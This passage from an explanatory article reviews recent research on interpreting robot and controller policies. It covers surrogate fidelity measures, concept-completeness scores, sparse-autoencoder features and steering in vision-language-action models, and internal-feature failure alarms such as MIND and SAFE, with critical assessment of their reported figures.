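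Even scattered disagreements are serious if the surrogate takes over the controls or if an overseer uses it to predict a whole journey. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025), which fits readable policies to trained agents, notes that small errors in pole balancing quickly compound and lead to failure. If a surrogate agreed with its controller 97 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of agreeing on 100 decisions in a row.

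### Random explanations can score well too

A partly random explanation can still agree with a model's chosen output most of the time. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) built an explanation of an image classifier that they knew to be perfect, because its concepts were the weights of the classifier's own last layer. They then replaced the importance of every concept with a random number. The surrogate still picked the same class as the classifier for 97.5 per cent of images. Agreement fell to 1.3 per cent only when they randomised the concepts as well.

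They therefore compare all of the output probabilities, not just the winner. If the classifier gives class i the probability pᵢ and the surrogate gives it qᵢ, the error for one image is

½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with nothing in common. Suppose a controller gives braking a probability of 90 per cent and a surrogate gives it 51 per cent. Both brake, so they agree fully by the usual measure, but the error is 0.39. For the explanation with random importances, the average error was 0.86.

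Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven published methods that discover concepts automatically. Four of them agreed with the classifier on about 99 per cent or more of the images, but their errors ranged from 0.20 to 0.63. The test used vision models and covered only a network's last layer, so we can't transfer the figures to Agua. Agua's final formula is a simple linear one, which Kumar and Ahuja recommend because people can follow it. But Agua's reported fidelity has the weakness they identified, because it measures only whether the outputs match.

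Comparing all the probabilities would also miss some unfaithful explanations, because two different computations can produce the same probabilities on every test input and different ones on other inputs.

### How much do the concepts leave out?

The van's surrogate failed because its list of concepts did not distinguish cyclists from vehicles. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst (2026), in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, tried to measure such omissions in Agua's own lists. They represent each concept as a direction among a network's activations, as a linear probe does, and calculate

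κ = (variation along the concept directions) / (total variation).

κ would be 1 if the concepts accounted for everything that changes in the neural network from one input to the next. For Agua's concept lists, κ was 0.13 for video streaming and attack detection, and 0.09 for congestion control.

These figures are not as bad as they sound, because the measured space has 3,096 dimensions and eight concepts can cover only eight directions in it. Much of the remaining variation may be noise that doesn't affect the output. It is also not entirely clear what the figures describe. Three unrelated controllers are unlikely to have layers of exactly the same size, and the paper also discusses representations produced by language models, so Niedermayer and colleagues may have measured the text descriptions behind Agua more than the controllers.

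They therefore propose a second score that ignores minor variation. It keeps only the directions in which the activations vary most, and measures how much of the total variation these can include before the concepts no longer cover them. Congestion scored about 76 per cent, which the researchers call "substantial". The other two scored between 58 and 64 per cent, or "moderate".

However, this score seems to be weak evidence that the concepts are the right ones. Eight random directions will almost always span an eight-dimensional space, so practically any list of concepts will pass as long as the method keeps no more main directions than there are concepts. The 76 per cent may mostly reflect how much of the variation lies in the eight largest directions. Scoring random directions in the same way would show how much the concepts add.

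Niedermayer and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may miss features that vary little but are critical to a decision. Suppose the van's network has one activation that is 1 when a stopped vehicle is ahead and another that is 1 when a cyclist is ahead, and both are otherwise 0. An activation that is 1 in a share p of cases has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for vehicles and 0.03 × 0.97 ≈ 0.03 for cyclists. A list that included vehicles but left out cyclists would therefore cover about 85 per cent of the variation, and leaving out a rarer hazard would lower the score even less.

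Changing Aurora's activations would test Agua's explanations more directly than any of these scores. Researchers could change them so that Agua detects "rapidly increasing latency" while the real delay stays constant, then see whether Aurora slows down. If it did, and random changes of the same size had no such effect, an operator would have a much better reason to believe the explanation than the 93.6 per cent fidelity score.

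## Can features inside a robot's policy warn of failure?

Researchers have run this kind of intervention on robot policies, and some have also used the activations to warn when an attempt is going wrong.

Most of this work concerns vision-language-action models, the kind of policy that controlled the household robots in the BEHAVIOR Challenge. Engineers usually start with a model that has learned from images and text on the web, then train it on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. The model learns to output the movement the person made, given the camera images and an instruction such as "put both moka pots on the stove". OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion weights, does this with one large network. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a "backbone" that processes the images and the instruction and an "action expert" that computes the movements.

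Findings about these models carry over only partly to reinforcement-learned agents, because these models learn mainly by imitation. An imitator has no reward to exploit and no value estimate to monitor, and it is unlikely to discover a strategy its teachers didn't know. But both kinds of model are large networks with unlabelled activations, and some developers now train imitators further by reinforcement learning.

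### Finding a feature and changing it

A sparse autoencoder can split a robot policy's activations into features, as it does for a chess network. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found that some features represented meanings or types of movement, while others responded only to particular training episodes. They also found that training on a small set of demonstrations made these memorised features more common.

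To steer a robot, researchers amplify or suppress a feature while the policy runs. If h is the list of activations, z the feature's current value and d its direction, they replace h with

h′ = h + (α − 1)z·d.

An α of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. A feature that is off has z = 0, so scaling can't switch it on. Researchers can instead hold the feature at a fixed high value throughout the attempt. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* used a related method, which doesn't need a sparse autoencoder, to change properties such as a robot's speed and direction without retraining it.

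### The object or its usual place?

Suppose a soup can stood in the same spot in every demonstration. A feature that is active when the robot reaches for the can may represent the can or the spot. Amplifying it sends the arm to the same place either way, so steering can't show which one it represents.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied features in five vision-language-action models and a simpler policy without language, using more than 420,000 attempts, nearly all simulated. They found features for 79 concepts, covering movements, objects and spatial relations. The features' effect on success varied by model. Removing a single feature made no difference in 28 per cent of cases for one model and 92 per cent for another. Reversing features at three times their strength lowered π0.5's success rate by 84 percentage points, but that of a version of OpenVLA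 by only 6.

Steering worked better for choosing a task. The researchers replaced π0.5's instruction with filler words and added a single direction to the activations in the model's backbone. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 12 when given only the filler and 139 when given the real instruction. The researchers computed the direction from attempts at the same task in the same scene, and did not test whether it could override a conflicting instruction.

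To test whether the policy's activations represented objects or places, the researchers recorded the activations from a whole attempt at one task and copied them into the policy while it attempted another. In simulation, π0.5's movements followed the recorded task 99.6 per cent of the time. For another model, GR00T, the figure was 57 per cent by one measure and 7 per cent by another. On a physical arm running π0.5, the robot performed the recorded task in all 26 attempts when activations were copied from one task to a second, and in 18 of 26 when they were copied the other way. It did so in none of 49 attempts without copying and in one of 48 with random activations of the same size. When the researchers moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 attempts.

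Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy runs motor programs tied to fixed coordinates. Their physical experiment seems weaker evidence for this than it looks. They overwrote the last two layers of the action expert, so the current scene could have little effect on the movement. In simulation, doing this with the same random starting values reproduced the recorded action exactly, so the arm was more or less replaying a recorded movement. Without the overwriting, the policy did reach for the displaced object.

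Ordinary tests are more convincing. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which moving the objects reduced π0.5's success rate from 92–98 per cent to 8–38 per cent. In their own tests, π0.5 failed one task from all 25 starting conditions in one group, but succeeded from 23 and 20 of the 25 in the neighbouring groups. A reviewer can find this weakness by moving the objects before approving the robot, without looking at any features.

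### Starting from moments in the task

Reviewing features one by one takes a lot of human effort. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) automate the search by starting from the robot's movements:

1. Software reduces the path of the robot's hand to a few key points, such that straight lines between them stay close to the real path.
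2. It groups similar key points by camera image, hand position, gripper state and progress through the task. Groups that occur in at least half of the attempts count as events, such as a grasp or a release.
3. It ranks features by how sharply their activity spikes, rises or falls at these events.
4. The researchers remove or rescale the top features and observe the robot.

In OpenVLA, removing one of the five top-ranked features lowered the success rate from 68 to 49 per cent on average, while removing a random feature made almost no difference. Removing a feature chosen by its average activity near the events lowered the rate only to 64 per cent, so the timing of a change is informative. In π0.5, the ranking hardly mattered. Removing a feature from the backbone had little effect, and removing almost any highly ranked feature from the action expert stopped the robot from working.

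Gentler changes can alter how a robot does a task. Amplifying either of two features by half made π0.5 lift a bowl 6 or 7 centimetres higher, and it still succeeded in all 50 attempts. But one of these features came from the random comparison group, so its effect can't be credited to the event ranking. On a physical robot told to approach red or yellow chips, suppressing a feature in one layer left the arm further from the correct chips. Jin and colleagues could not reliably control which colour the arm approached, and they kept the changes small because large ones might cause dangerous movements.

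They acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. The method also misses events that don't change the hand's path, such as an object slipping from the gripper, which a monitor should notice.

### An alarm made of named features

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) present MIND, a system that uses features to detect and describe failures. MIND starts from a fixed list of concepts. Some describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others the policy's next movement, such as "gripper closing next". A feature gets a concept's name if the concept is true in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the feature is active, and the feature is active in at least 5 per cent of the cases where the concept is true. The researchers then check the name on new attempts.

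During an attempt, MIND records whether each named feature is on, how often it has been on over three recent periods, and how often it has switched on or off. In the basic version, a linear formula turns these numbers z into a failure score, s = w·z + w₀. The alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. The same formula provides the explanation, because the difference from the average score s̄ of successful attempts splits into one part per number:

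s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ).

Suppose the feature for "bowl grasped" is normally on in 40 per cent of recent frames but has not come on this time. With a weight of −5, it adds −5 × (0 − 0.4) = 2 to the score. Software adds up the contributions for each concept, and a language model writes a short note from the record and the largest contributions.

If a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy mislocated the bowl or closed the gripper too early. MIND would report an early closure if "gripper closing next" was active while "gripper near bowl" was not.

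This reading relies heavily on inactive features as evidence. A feature that passes the naming rule may still miss 95 per cent of the cases in which its concept is true, so its inactivity doesn't show that the policy lacks the information. On the physical robot, linear probes could decode every concept on the list from the policy's activations, including concepts for which no feature had passed the naming rule.

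### How well the alarm detects failures

Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND with a monitor that reads all the activations and gives no explanation. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The percentages in brackets are the share of successful attempts that set off a false alarm.

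| Policy and tasks | All activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, tasks with different objects | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, tasks with different goals | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
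| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid on a stove | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

Using only named features evidently reduces accuracy only slightly. Any advantage is small. For π0.5 in simulation, halving the false alarms reduces them from five to about three among 88 successful attempts. For those tasks, the researchers also replaced the linear formula with a tree-based score, so the exact split into concepts doesn't directly apply.

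The high scores come from complete attempts. OpenVLA's failed attempts ran until time was up, and about two thirds of their frames came after the failure had begun, so the monitors had plenty of time to detect it. The LingBot scores are much lower, but they cover only the opening frames, and many of the failures with the pot happened later and could hardly have been visible in those frames.

MIND's alarm also tends to come after a failure. Ahmed and colleagues date a failure from the last time the robot drops the object, or from the point by which 90 per cent of successful attempts have reached a stage that the failed one never reaches, whichever is earlier. For π0.5 in simulation, MIND typically raised the alarm 10 steps after that moment, compared with 25 steps for the monitor of all activations and 158 for a simple rule that sounded the alarm once an attempt had lasted unusually long.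 MIND therefore detects failures quickly, but a supervisor would need an earlier warning to prevent the robot from dropping something.

### Warning while the robot can still recover

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, tested whether a warning comes in time. They saved the simulator's state at intervals during OpenVLA's attempts at ten tasks, then ran the policy several times from each saved state to estimate its chance of success. The "point of no return" is the moment after which this estimate never again exceeds 10 per cent. This is a strict deadline for a warning, because a person might still be able to rescue the attempt later.

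Before that point, a predictor using sparse features had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for one using the raw activations, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. How useful the warnings are depends on the predicted probability of failure that triggers the alarm.

| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Typical warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
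| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

About half of the attempts in this experiment failed. If a more reliable robot failed in 5 of 100 attempts and the rates for the middle threshold still applied, the supervisor would get about 24 false alarms (0.25 × 95) and fewer than 3 timely warnings (0.55 × 5). A supervisor who has to check about nine alarms to find one real problem will probably start to ignore them.

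Rogers and colleagues also looked for individual features associated with failure. Of the 30 attempts in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed. In videos of these failures, the robot was close to the object it was supposed to handle and had nearly stopped moving. Knowing this would help a supervisor, though a camera or motion sensor could also detect a stalled arm.

Other features may only indicate that a task is difficult. OpenVLA succeeded in only 12 per cent of attempts to put both moka pots on the stove, so a feature that responded to the pots in this task would predict failure fairly well without detecting anything going wrong. The predictor as a whole may also rely on task difficulty. Rogers and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of always guessing the more common outcome, but guessing from each task's success rate would have been a tougher baseline.

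### New tasks and real robots

An alarm has to work in conditions its designers did not record. MIND met part of this requirement in simulation, where some of its names for OpenVLA's features remained accurate on an unseen task. *SAFE* (2025), a detector that reduces a policy's internal features to a single failure score, also worked on unseen tasks, both in simulation and on real robots. But such detectors set their alarm thresholds from earlier attempts, and these thresholds may be wrong if the robot's surroundings change.

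*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the SAFE method with clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. Adding attempts with similar changes to the data used to train the detector and set its thresholds improved detection in simulation and on a real arm, but not always enough to make the detector useful. With one policy on the real arm, the average F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but a detector that called every attempt a failure would have scored 0.73. With another policy, the improved detector scored 0.81, against 0.77 for always predicting failure.

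MIND's results on a real robot are also uncertain. Its basic version did not do clearly better than chance on either task. The best of several versions that Ahmed and colleagues had specified in advance caught 8 of 11 failures on the stove task, with one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. It typically raised the alarm two seconds before the human operator stopped the robot. That could be enough time to prevent damage, but choosing the best version after seeing the results probably overstates how well it would work in use. All 11 failures involved the lid, and the monitor had learned from other attempts at the same task, so this experiment doesn't show that the alarm would work on a new task.

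### What to do when the alarm goes off

If a supervisor can only stop the robot, a failure score without an explanation may be enough. Named features are worth the extra work if they help the supervisor choose between stopping the robot, letting it try again and moving an object. Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether they help with this choice. They checked the notes against MIND's records and the simulator, but did not give the notes to supervisors. MIND also has no method for recovering from a failure.

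The notes described the records fairly well. For OpenVLA, 85 to 89 per cent of the language model's answers about matters such as grasping and placing agreed with them. But the notes gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. On the real stove task, they were right for 3 of the 8 failures the researchers could label, and sometimes confused a lid the robot had never grasped with one it had failed to put down in the right place. A supervisor would have to respond differently to these two problems. On the cup task, the language model classified at most 2 of the 8 successful attempts as normal.

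A feature's name would also be an unsafe basis for correcting the robot's movement. In OpenVLA, holding a feature at a high value made the arm move in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement concepts, with at least 92 per cent of steps going that way, up from at most 25 per cent. In π0.5, amplifying a feature that reliably accompanied movement in one direction had the opposite effect, reducing the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, because linear probes trained on the same movements showed it too. A supervisor who amplified "move right" to keep the arm away from a person on the left could therefore send it towards them. The researchers have not yet tried these changes on the physical robot.

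Engineers who investigate a failure afterwards have more time to test what a feature does. For policies with a separate backbone and action expert, Grant and colleagues suggest first using the robot's movement to locate the fault. A robot that moves without hesitation to the wrong place probably has a fault in the action expert, while one that never settles into a movement probably has one in the backbone. They base this on faults they caused by copying activations, so it still needs to be checked on failures that occur naturally. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) links features to a specific type of failure and uses them to change the policy. Before returning such a policy to service, engineers would have to test it with the objects in new places, because a repair that works only in the recorded layout would leave the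 robot as fragile as before.
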